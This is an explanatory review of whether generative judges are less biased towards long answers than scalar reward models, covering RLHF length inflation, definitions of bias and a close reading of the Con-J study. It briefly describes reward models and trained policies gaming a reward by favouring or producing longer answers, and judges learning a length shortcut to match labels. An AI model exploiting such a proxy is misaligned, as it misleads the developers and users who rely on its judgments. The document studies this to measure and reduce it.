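# Are Generative Judges Less Biased Towards Long Answers than Scalar Reward Models?

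## What are scalar reward models and generative judges, and how do they learn to favour length?

A preference model is an AI model that reads a question with candidate answers and predicts which answer people would like better. Chatbot developers use preference models in both training and evaluation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference model scores a chatbot's answers, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. In evaluation, the preference model picks the better of two chatbots' answers, replacing human raters, who are slow and expensive. A flaw in the preference model therefore distorts both what the chatbot learns and how people rank it.

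Bias towards long answers is among the best documented of these flaws. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. One answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. Another is presented as a detailed examination of the decimal values but concludes the opposite. A preference model with a length bias picks the longer, incorrect answer.

The two main kinds of preference model are scalar reward models, which output a single number for each answer, and generative judges, which state in text which answer is better, usually after giving reasons. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li et al., 2024) reported that generative judges are less susceptible than scalar models to biases in their training data, and gave length as a typical example.

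Both kinds of model usually learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). The source of the labels varies, as three datasets used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) show. In WebGPT, human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels follow upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write the worse answers. Developers hold some pairs back from training to test the model. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs on which its choice matches the label, and guessing would score 50%.

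### Scalar reward models

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and add a small output layer. The model reads the prompt and one answer, and the new layer turns its internal state into a score, r. The labels don't say what any score should be, only which of two answers should score higher. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

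P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

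loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to the loss. The contribution drops to 0.05 if the chosen answer leads by three points and rises to 3.05 if it trails by three. Training therefore adjusts the model's weights most in response to pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin.

A trained scalar model takes little compute to run. It can rank any number of answers, so it suits best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its scores can also serve as the reward for training a policy, the model whose answers are being scored.

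### Generative judges

A generative judge needs no extra layer, because its verdict is ordinary text. Its prompt contains the user's question, both answers and instructions. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) instruct a judge at Meta to set out criteria for a good answer, compare the two answers in detail and, where it helps, draft a reference answer. Their prompt also includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The model then writes its rationale, the reasons that accompany the verdict, and ends with A or B in a fixed format that a program can read. Because the verdict comes last, the model generates it with the rationale as part of its input.

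Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, distinguish "thinking" judges, which reason before choosing A or B, from "answer-only" judges, which choose immediately. Some generative judges write a number instead. For example, one version of J1 reads a single answer, reasons about it and gives it a mark from 0 to 10. It is still a generative judge because it writes the mark as text instead of computing it with an added layer.

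Methods for making such judges have developed quickly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a progression from prompting, through fine-tuning and training on contrasts, to reinforcement learning. Prompting means asking a general-purpose model to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped to establish this approach.

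Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example judgments. A larger model can write the examples, or the judge can write its own. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes a self-taught version called STaR, in which the judge writes many rationales and then trains on those that led to the right verdict.

Ye and colleagues point out a weakness of imitation. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and the same sentence with the answers swapped are almost identical as text, but each is a good judgment for some pair. A model can learn the shared phrasing without learning when each version applies. Training on contrasting judgments addresses this with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model sees a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair, and training makes the right one more probable relative to the wrong one.

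In reinforcement learning, the judge writes several judgments of each pair of answers and receives a reward for each. *S2J* (2025) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the text of successful judgments more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues add a reward for reaching the correct verdict with the answers in either order, because many judges give a different verdict when the order is swapped.

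The training method can greatly affect how often a judge agrees with the labels. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to compare short stories. Before training, it agreed with the labels 60.0% of the time. Self-teaching brought it to 60.7%, imitating a larger model's reasoning to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning to 83.2%. The labels in this test came from a bigger judge that the team had trained on Reddit votes, so people might have agreed with the small judge less than 83.2% of the time.

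### How a correlation with length enters the model

If the chosen answers in a dataset are usually longer than the rejected ones, this may be partly because fuller answers can be better and partly because of how raters judge them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people often struggle to evaluate complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness.

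The Bradley-Terry loss has no way to tell these cases apart. It rewards any feature that helps to put pairs in the labelled order. Take a simple reward that adds up a few features, one of them the word count with some weight b. Each training pair pushes b up or down in proportion to

(words in chosen − words in rejected) × (1 − P(chosen preferred))

At the start every probability is about 0.5, so if chosen answers are longer on average, b rises. It stops rising once length adds nothing to what the other features predict. If the model could recognise quality perfectly, length would add little to the prediction, but checking an argument is harder than detecting length.

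Now suppose that training ends with

reward = 2 × correct + 0.01 × words

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer of 100 words scores 2 + 1 = 3. A wrong answer of 350 words scores 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 and wins. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the right answer comes out ahead is sigmoid(−0.5), or about 0.38. The tipping point is a gap of 200 words. With a gap of only 50 words the right answer would have won with probability 0.82, so on pairs of similar length this model would look perfectly sound.

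A generative judge has no explicit weight for word count, but it is trained with the same labels. In RLCD, the longer answer is labelled "chosen" in 63.1% of pairs. If a judge gets a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise, always picking the longer answer gets an average reward of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The reward doesn't depend on the rationale, so praising the longer answer's thoroughness gets as much as finding a real error in the shorter answer. Self-teaching and contrastive training introduce the skew in a similar way, because they use the labels to separate good judgments from bad ones. Only a judge that hasn't been trained on the dataset avoids its particular skew.

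Models can also exaggerate skews in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from the Skywork collection, a training set for many open reward models. The skews were moderate. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and for technical jargon the figure was 54.4%. The team then built counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the correlation between the feature and the verdict averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for human raters. These averages don't isolate length, but the paper reports that models picked the wordier version 60.1% of the time when length was the feature being tested.

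### Bias from the labels and bias from pretraining

A length preference that a model learns from a pattern in its preference labels is a dataset-induced bias. The model may also have a length preference from pretraining. Rebalancing the preference pairs removes only the pattern in those pairs, so it doesn't remove this earlier preference.

The first prompted judges showed signs of a length preference before any training on a given dataset. Zheng and colleagues padded answers with rephrased list items that added no information, and found that the judges they tested tended to favour the padded version, though GPT-4 did so much less than the others. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. Neither result shows that the bias comes from pretraining, because GPT-4 had already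 gone through RLHF and may have learned to favour length from earlier preference labels.

A cleaner test is to train reward models from different base models on identical preference data and see whether they still disagree. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using scalar reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions leaned towards words of achievement and freedom and the Gemma versions towards words of love and friendship, as their base models had done. The gap narrowed during training but took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to nearly close. With a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even then. The experiment shows that a scalar reward model carries over more from its base model than its new output layer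 might suggest, but it tested values, so it doesn't establish that length preferences persist in the same way.

### Length in RLHF, then and now

A study by Singhal and colleagues made length a central worry. They trained scalar reward models on three datasets, then used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training.

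| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | Correlation of reward with length | Reward model accuracy | Share of reward gain that remains at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% | 27.2% |

WebGPT's labels have the mildest skew towards longer answers, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. The reward model was also least accurate on this dataset, which fits the idea that models rely on length when they can't detect quality.

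Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The policy trained this way beat the pre-RLHF policy in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, while the policy trained with the learned reward model had won 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour length. But picking the longest of eight answers from the original policy won only 48% and 52%, even though those answers were longer still, so the raters weren't judging on length alone.

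On WebGPT, balancing the data removed the correlation with length but left a reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6% accuracy. On RLCD, it only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. In most individual training pairs, the model scored the two answers almost equally. Its most confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, including the ones it got badly wrong.

Since 2023, developers have begun to curate preference data with length in mind, and some have overcorrected, producing reward models that are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded correct one (477 words). An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when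 the correct answer was concise, but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, among the best available, penalised padded answers, sometimes scoring them below concise wrong ones.

Prompted generative judges also seem to have improved, at least on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on it, and all had verbosity bias scores below 0.011. However, MT-Bench hardly separates strong judges from weak ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451 and 0.457 for agreement on MT-Bench, but 0.309 and 0.606 on the harder JudgeBench. On the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) disagreed with human raters most on length and vagueness.

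## When is a preference for longer answers a bias?

A judge that often picks the longer answer may be right, because longer answers are often better. Length bias means that a change in length changes the judge's verdict even though the quality of the answers stays the same. This includes marking an answer down purely for being long.

Zhou and colleagues give a formal version of this idea in JudgeBiasBench, their test set for twelve kinds of bias. An ideal verdict depends only on how well each answer does the task:

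verdict = f(quality of answer 1, quality of answer 2)

A real judge's verdict may also depend on features that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone or verbosity, and on the context, such as the order of the answers:

verdict = f(qualities, irrelevant features, context)

A judge is biased if its verdicts shift systematically when irrelevant features or the context change but the quality of the answers stays the same. Showing a length bias takes at least two verdicts, on answers that differ in length but not in quality.

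### Bias and error

A judge can also get a verdict wrong because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to assess the answers. Zhou and colleagues call this judgment error, and they criticise earlier test sets for counting it as bias. In one of their two examples, a user asks for the square root of 36. One answer says 6, and the other says 7, claiming that 7 times 7 is 36. In the other example, a user asks what "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there" means. The right answer is that the speaker let the awkward silence continue. The wrong answer, suggested by the familiar idiom "break the ice", is that the speaker tried to start a conversation. A judge can prefer either wrong answer simply because it missed the mistake, without being influenced by an irrelevant feature.

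The same test applies to length. In the earlier example, a judge prefers the long, wrong comparison of 0.9 and 0.11. If someone shortens the wrong answer without changing its claim and the judge now chooses correctly, the length caused the error. If the judge still chooses wrongly, it probably can't compare decimals.

In practice, length bias is hard to separate from error in judging quality. A judge that can't assess quality is more likely to rely on length, as the WebGPT results suggested. A more capable judge may therefore show less length bias simply because it is better at assessing quality.

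### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

Suppose the longer answer is the better one in 60 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge picks the longer answer 60 times, so a judge that picks it only 50 times must be wrong on at least 10 pairs. Removing all correlation between verdicts and length would therefore make a good judge worse.

Even researchers who try to remove length bias are unsure how much of the preference for longer answers should remain. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is uncorrelated with length. It notes that people tend to rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

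Saito and colleagues argue that verbosity differs from gender and race, which a fair decision should ignore. A judge should take verbosity into account because wordiness can make an answer less useful, so it would make no sense to require that long and short answers win equally often.

Fein and colleagues state a more suitable target for their mathematics test: length should not change the reward when correctness is the same, which is "not global length neutrality." Extra words should never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. This standard is easy to apply to school mathematics, where a solution can be longer or shorter and still be correct, but harder to apply to a travel blog, where the amount of detail is part of the quality.

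The best length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, illustrate this with a reward that depends on how concise an answer is:

reward = β × (conciseness − γ)²

With a negative β, the reward is highest when conciseness equals γ and falls on either side. The value of γ is higher for summaries than for creative writing, so an extra paragraph can make a summary worse but improve creative writing. Applying the same penalty per word to every prompt can't be right for both.

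### Desirability and information

If longer answers win because they say more, the preference may be reasonable. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate these effects. They assume that the quality an annotator sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly the information in the answer that the question doesn't already determine.

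They tested the idea on 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. GPT-4 wrote the answers and also judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. To vary desirability, they pasted the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also won less than half the time, although their information mass was similar to that of ordinary answers. To vary information, they asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

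GPT-4 was thus not judging answers by length alone. Hu and colleagues asked for answers in five ranges of length and found that its preference for longer answers also had a limit. The ordinary answers averaged 364 words.

| Requested length (words) | Average length (words) | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
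| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

In the last row, measured information kept rising while the win rate fell. If the formula is right, desirability must have dropped in the longest answers.

The formula is an assumption, however, and entropy measures how much information an answer contains, whether or not the reader needs it. In one of the paper's own cases, a model wrote more than 575 words when asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter one, but the human raters preferred the shorter one. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the question didn't call for it.

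Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work in the technology industry to compare the answers. Concise answers did even worse with these people than with GPT-4, winning 10.8% of comparisons against 16.0%. Detailed answers won 61.6%, against 65.8% with GPT-4. The people ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order as ten scalar reward models, which all gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest. Hu and colleagues take the reward models' ranking as a sign of length bias, but since people ranked the answers the same way, the order alone doesn't show that the models were biased.

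### Do judges favour length more than people do?

If people also prefer longer answers, the natural benchmark for a judge is the rate at which people choose them. Bharadwaj and colleagues apply this standard to their counterfactual pairs, where a good model should pick the wordier version about as often as people do, and on the same pairs. Matching the overall rate still leaves room for many disagreements. If a model and a group of raters each pick the wordier version 60% of the time, but independently of each other, they disagree on 48% of pairs.

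Saito and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. They first had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative-writing prompts, with 100 answers to each. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. Since the longer answers may have been better, they then turned to HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels. The human raters leaned towards longer answers too. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues turned this gap into a score:

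verbosity bias = error rate where people chose the shorter answer − error rate where people chose the longer answer

An "error" here is any disagreement with the human label. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, one that errs equally often in both groups scores 0, and one that leans towards short answers gets a negative score. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The score doesn't account for how much longer one answer is, so it can hide a bias that appears only when the difference is very large.

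Newer data show a smaller gap. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve prompted generative judges, none newer than GPT-5. Annotators and judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Averaged over languages and criteria, the judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than the annotators did. The gap was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

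On overall quality, judges and annotators favoured the longer answer about equally when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it by 9.1 points more than the annotators did. *Cheems* (2025) reports a similar tendency in Chinese data. Both human and GPT annotators tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but the human annotators tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large.

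When annotators in PRIMEAPE saw no difference between two answers but a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A judge without a length bias should have split these cases about evenly, unless the longer answers had small advantages that the annotators thought too slight to count. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content varied together in these pairs, so this remains possible.

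The human rate also varies by language. In Hindi, the annotators favoured the longer answer 77.0% of the time, slightly more often than the judges did (74.2%), while in Norwegian they did so only 52.7% of the time. A judge that favoured longer answers equally often in both languages could look biased towards length in one and against it in the other.

### Labels, careful judgment and human values

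"What people prefer" can mean the labels in a dataset, the judgment people would make after careful thought, or what helps the people who use the answer. A judge can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

Saito and colleagues argue that when an AI judge replaces human annotators, it only has to reach the same conclusions the annotators would. By this standard, it doesn't matter whether the longer answers are more helpful, and a judge that copies the annotators' length bias succeeds.

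Training a judge to agree with the labels can favour a bias that the annotators don't have. Suppose that annotators chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, each time because it was better. A judge can recognise the better answer in half of the pairs where it is longer and half of those where it is shorter. If the judge guesses at random on the rest, it agrees with 75% of the labels and scores 0 on Saito and colleagues' measure. If it instead picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure, it scores 0.5 but agrees with 80% of the labels, so training for agreement favours this strategy.

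People can still prefer longer answers when they judge carefully. The annotators of PRIMEAPE checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for every preference, taking about 12 minutes per pair, and they favoured the longer answer 67.8% of the time on overall quality. Haste alone therefore can't explain this preference, although only one annotator labelled each pair, with a later review.

Even careful raters may want something different from the person who will read the answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a dataset in which medical experts and ordinary users write their own prompts and rate the replies. The experts ask about niche topics, get long technical replies and like them. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn that such questions deserve long technical answers, although that preference came from the experts. It would then predict the ratings in its dataset well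 but serve a worried patient badly.

### Why preference labels can't identify the cause

If the better answer in a dataset is always the longer one, the labels can't show whether a model has learned to recognise quality or length. Take a scalar reward model of the form

reward = a × quality + b × words

and suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is one point better and 100 words longer than the rejected one. The difference in reward is then a + 100b. A model that cares only about quality (a = 2, b = 0) and a model that cares only about length (a = 0, b = 0.02) both produce a difference of 2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, both give the chosen answer a probability of 0.88, so they have exactly the same loss. They part ways only on a new kind of pair. If the better answer is 100 words shorter, the first model still gives it a probability of 0.88, while the second gives it 0.12.

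More pairs of the original kind wouldn't help. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general limit on preference data, because many reward functions fit the same labels however large the sample. They call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are known. Whether length counts as spurious can therefore depend on what else the researchers measure. Length may add nothing if they record how completely each answer covers the question, but otherwise it acts as a proxy for coverage and looks relevant.

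Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a condition for separating the causes. Every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the data, including good short answers and bad long ones. If two features always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great deal of data.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared drafts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks, with prompts that set three levels of quality. The higher-quality draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of the 1,530 comparisons, so only about 11 comparisons could show whether a lawyer recognised quality or preferred length. The lawyers spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer draft.

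They then reversed the difference in length. If an excellent draft had 1,000 words and a weaker one 600, they generated a new version of the weaker draft with about 1,400 words. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons. They had originally preferred the excellent draft 70.3% of the time, but now did so only 43.7% of the time. To divide the original preference into parts, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer had helped the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

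0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part of the original advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so L is about two thirds of the advantage. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval for L of 5.7 to 20.5 points.

Even this experiment doesn't show that the lawyers had a length bias. As Yang and colleagues note, the longer drafts may have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to think better of them. Reversing the lengths reveals a bias only if the added words have no value to the reader.

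## What did the study behind the robustness claim do and find?

The claim that generative judges resist dataset-induced bias comes from work on one judge, Con-J, named after the contrasting judgments it learns from. Ye and colleagues introduced Con-J in an October 2024 preprint. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) presented a revised account, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The revised results include a breakdown of accuracy by answer length, which is the study's most informative evidence on length.

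### How Con-J learns to judge

Con-J is built from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. It is prompted to choose the better of two answers based on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and it outputs a rationale followed by a 1 or a 2. Con-J is trained on right and wrong judgments that the base model generated.

One of the paper's examples asks for the height of a box with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base of 16 square decimetres. One answer correctly says 6 decimetres and the other says 5. The base model judges this pair eight times, with enough randomness that its judgments can differ. A judgment counts as positive if it picks the answer labelled better, and as negative if it picks the other answer or doesn't clearly pick either. Ye and colleagues then match positive judgments with negative ones, which gives up to four contrasts per preference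 pair.

Sometimes the base model picks the same answer all eight times, which leaves nothing to contrast. Ye and colleagues therefore also give it hints. In one prompt they tell it that the answer of 6 is better and ask why, and in another they do the same for the answer of 5. The base model then argues for whichever answer it was told is better, so almost any preference pair can supply a contrast.

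Judgments longer than 512 tokens get cut off before the verdict, and these count as negative too. When the team didn't count them as negative, Con-J's judgments kept getting longer during training.

Con-J then trains on the contrasts with DPO. For a positive judgment j⁺ and a negative judgment j⁻, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(η × [log(π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)) − log(π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻))])

Here π(j) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole text of judgment j, π₀(j) is the probability that a frozen copy of the base model assigns to it, and η is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If η is 1 and training doubles the probability of the positive judgment and halves that of the negative one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but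 it compares two judgments of the same answers instead of two answers.

DPO rewards only the gap between the positive and negative judgments, so both can become less likely as long as the negative one does so faster. To counter this, Ye and colleagues also train the model to imitate positive judgments, giving this term a weight of one millionth. Adding it raised accuracy in mathematics from 81.3% to 85.0%.

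### Accuracy on ordinary preference data

The main comparison used three commercial datasets the team had built, with about 120,000 preference pairs for text creation (such as poems and headlines), 50,000 for school mathematics and 50,000 for code. One person labelled each pair and another checked the label. Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and two scalar models from the same base model on the same data. One scalar model scores each answer separately, while the other reads both answers together and outputs a single number for the comparison.

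| Model | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Scalar model, answers scored separately | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Scalar model, answers read together | 69.2% | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Con-J before training | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Con-J trained by imitation only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Con-J trained without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
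| Con-J without rationales | 72.6% | 84.1% | 71.0% |

Con-J leads the ordinary scalar model by a statistically significant 3.0 percentage points in text creation, but its leads of 0.2 points in mathematics and 0.7 in code are not significant. The preprint has the same figures for these models, but its abstract describes Con-J's performance as "comparable" to the scalar model's, while the conference abstract says Con-J outperforms it. "Comparable" is the better description for mathematics and code.

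The lower half of the table shows which parts of the method matter. Imitating positive judgments barely improved on the untrained model. Leaving out the hints lowered the text creation score by 11.1 points, while leaving out the rationales caused no measurable drop. The version that writes only a 1 or a 2 scored 72.6% in text creation, so written reasons can't explain Con-J's lead over the scalar models there. Ye and colleagues say it is an open question why Con-J does better on realistic data and whether bias plays a role.

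They also released a public version of Con-J, trained on an 80,000-pair release of the Skywork collection. On RewardBench, a common test of preference models, it roughly matched GPT-4o. They didn't compare this version with any scalar model. Zhang, Cao and colleagues later tested it alongside their own judges in *CompassJudger-2* (2025). It scored 87.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.2 for InternLM2-20B-reward, a scalar model almost three times as large. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the factually correct answer, it scored only 38.1, while Zhang and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter judge scored 63.1. The models also differ in training data and base model, so these scores don't settle whether generative judges are better than scalar models, but they suggest that Con-J's accuracy on its own datasets doesn't carry over to all kinds of judging.

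### The bias experiment

In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues illustrate dataset-induced bias with a shampoo example. A person picks the yellow bottle for its quality, and the model learns to prefer yellow. The bias experiment deliberately creates a coincidence like this and measures how strongly it biases each model.

The experiment uses pairs of answers to mathematics problems in which only the chosen answer reaches the right solution. This filter strengthens the design because the right verdict is clear regardless of the answers' lengths.

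Ye and colleagues then alter a share γ (gamma) of the training pairs and leave the others as they were. With γ = 0 the data contain no added bias, and with γ = 1 every pair is biased. They planted two biases, in separate runs:

- For verbosity bias, GPT-4o restates the chosen answer without new information, and the restatement goes at the end of that answer.
- For format bias, GPT-4o rewrites the chosen answer in simple, everyday language and the rejected answer in precise mathematical language. The instructions tell it to keep the meaning and the length the same.

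Each trained model is then tested on two sets of pairs, one unmodified and one with the planted bias reversed. In the verbosity test, this means the wrong answer now has the extra text. A judge that ignores the extra text should do as well on the reversed pairs as on the unmodified ones, while a judge that always picks the answer with the extra text would score 0% on the reversed pairs.

The team compared a scalar model, Con-J and Con-J without rationales in both training and testing. The version without rationales learns much like a scalar model that reads both answers together, except that the scalar model's verdict comes from a new output layer. Its positive and negative judgments differ by only one digit, and the text they share cancels out of the DPO loss, so training only raises the odds of the right digit over the wrong one, relative to the base model. Comparing the two versions of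 Con-J therefore shows what the rationales contribute, while comparing either version with the scalar model also reflects the effects of the new layer and its training settings.

When γ is 1, a model can get every training pair right by looking only for the added text. All three models exceeded 99% on their training data in this setting, whereas Con-J reached 85.0% on ordinary mathematics pairs after training on unbiased data. Con-J therefore learned the planted feature too, unless it memorised the pairs.

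### Results for the three models

Ye and colleagues report that Con-J outperformed the scalar model when the training data were biased. They plot these results as curves but don't tabulate the scalar model's accuracy at each level of bias. They attribute Con-J's advantage to its written reasons and to knowledge it keeps from pretraining.

On the reversed test sets, Con-J without rationales did significantly worse than Con-J once γ exceeded 0.2 for format bias and 0.33 for verbosity bias. Both judges are generative, so these thresholds show when rationales start to help, but not when Con-J starts to beat a scalar model.

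The threshold for verbosity is high compared with the skew in real datasets. Suppose that the chosen answer is longer in all of the biased pairs and in half of the others. The share of pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one is then

γ + (1 − γ) / 2

At γ = 0.33, the share is 66.5%. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, it ranged from 55.7% to 63.1%, equivalent to a γ of 0.11 to 0.26. By this rough conversion, all three datasets fall below the level at which rationales made a significant difference. The conversion assumes that a planted restatement and a natural difference in length are equally easy to learn. If natural differences are harder to learn, because they vary in size and often reflect real quality, the equivalent γ would be even lower.

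On unmodified test pairs, Con-J did about as well with rationales as without them. It also remained noticeably more accurate than the untrained model when up to two thirds of the training pairs had format bias, so it still learned something useful from partly biased data.

### Accuracy by answer length

For verbosity bias at γ = 1, Ye and colleagues split the unmodified pairs by whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. The two versions of Con-J have similar averages over all these pairs, but the split shows a large difference between them.

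| Judge | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter or equal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 67.95% | 58.71% | 9.2 points |
| Con-J without rationales | 83.01% | 47.14% | 35.9 points |

Without rationales, Con-J does very well on pairs where the right answer is the longer one, and slightly worse than chance on pairs where it isn't. With rationales, its accuracy falls 15.1 points on the first group and rises 11.6 points on the second. The accuracy gap between the two groups equals Saito and colleagues' verbosity bias score, so Con-J scores 0.36 without rationales and 0.09 with them.

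The average depends on the mix of pairs. If s is the share in which the chosen answer is longer, the two versions tie when

67.95s + 58.71(1 − s) = 83.01s + 47.14(1 − s)

This gives s = 0.43, with both averages at 62.7%. Ye and colleagues don't state the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, but since they found the averages comparable, it is probably close to 43%. If the share were 60%, which is common in preference data, the same accuracies would average 64.3% with rationales and 68.7% without. Someone choosing on overall accuracy alone would pick the judge without rationales, which is more biased and so the wrong choice for any use in which long answers are often bad.

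The same figures show how often each version picks the longer answer, if pairs of equal length are too few to matter. With rationales, Con-J picks the longer answer in 68.0% of pairs where that answer is right and 41.3% where it is wrong. Without rationales, the rates are 83.0% and 52.9%. Rationales therefore made Con-J less likely to choose the longer answer, whether or not it was right. But the gap between the two rates is 26.7 points with rationales and 30.2 without, so by this measure rationales didn't help Con-J tell right solutions from wrong ones.

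Con-J also performed poorly here. Its average must lie between 58.7% and 68.0%, whatever the mix of pairs. On the ordinary mathematics test, the untrained model scored 63.4%, and Con-J scored 85.0% after training on unbiased data. The filtered pairs may be somewhat easier or harder than the ordinary ones, but Con-J seems to have learned little or nothing about judging mathematics from the fully biased data. It was still less affected by the bias than the version without rationales.

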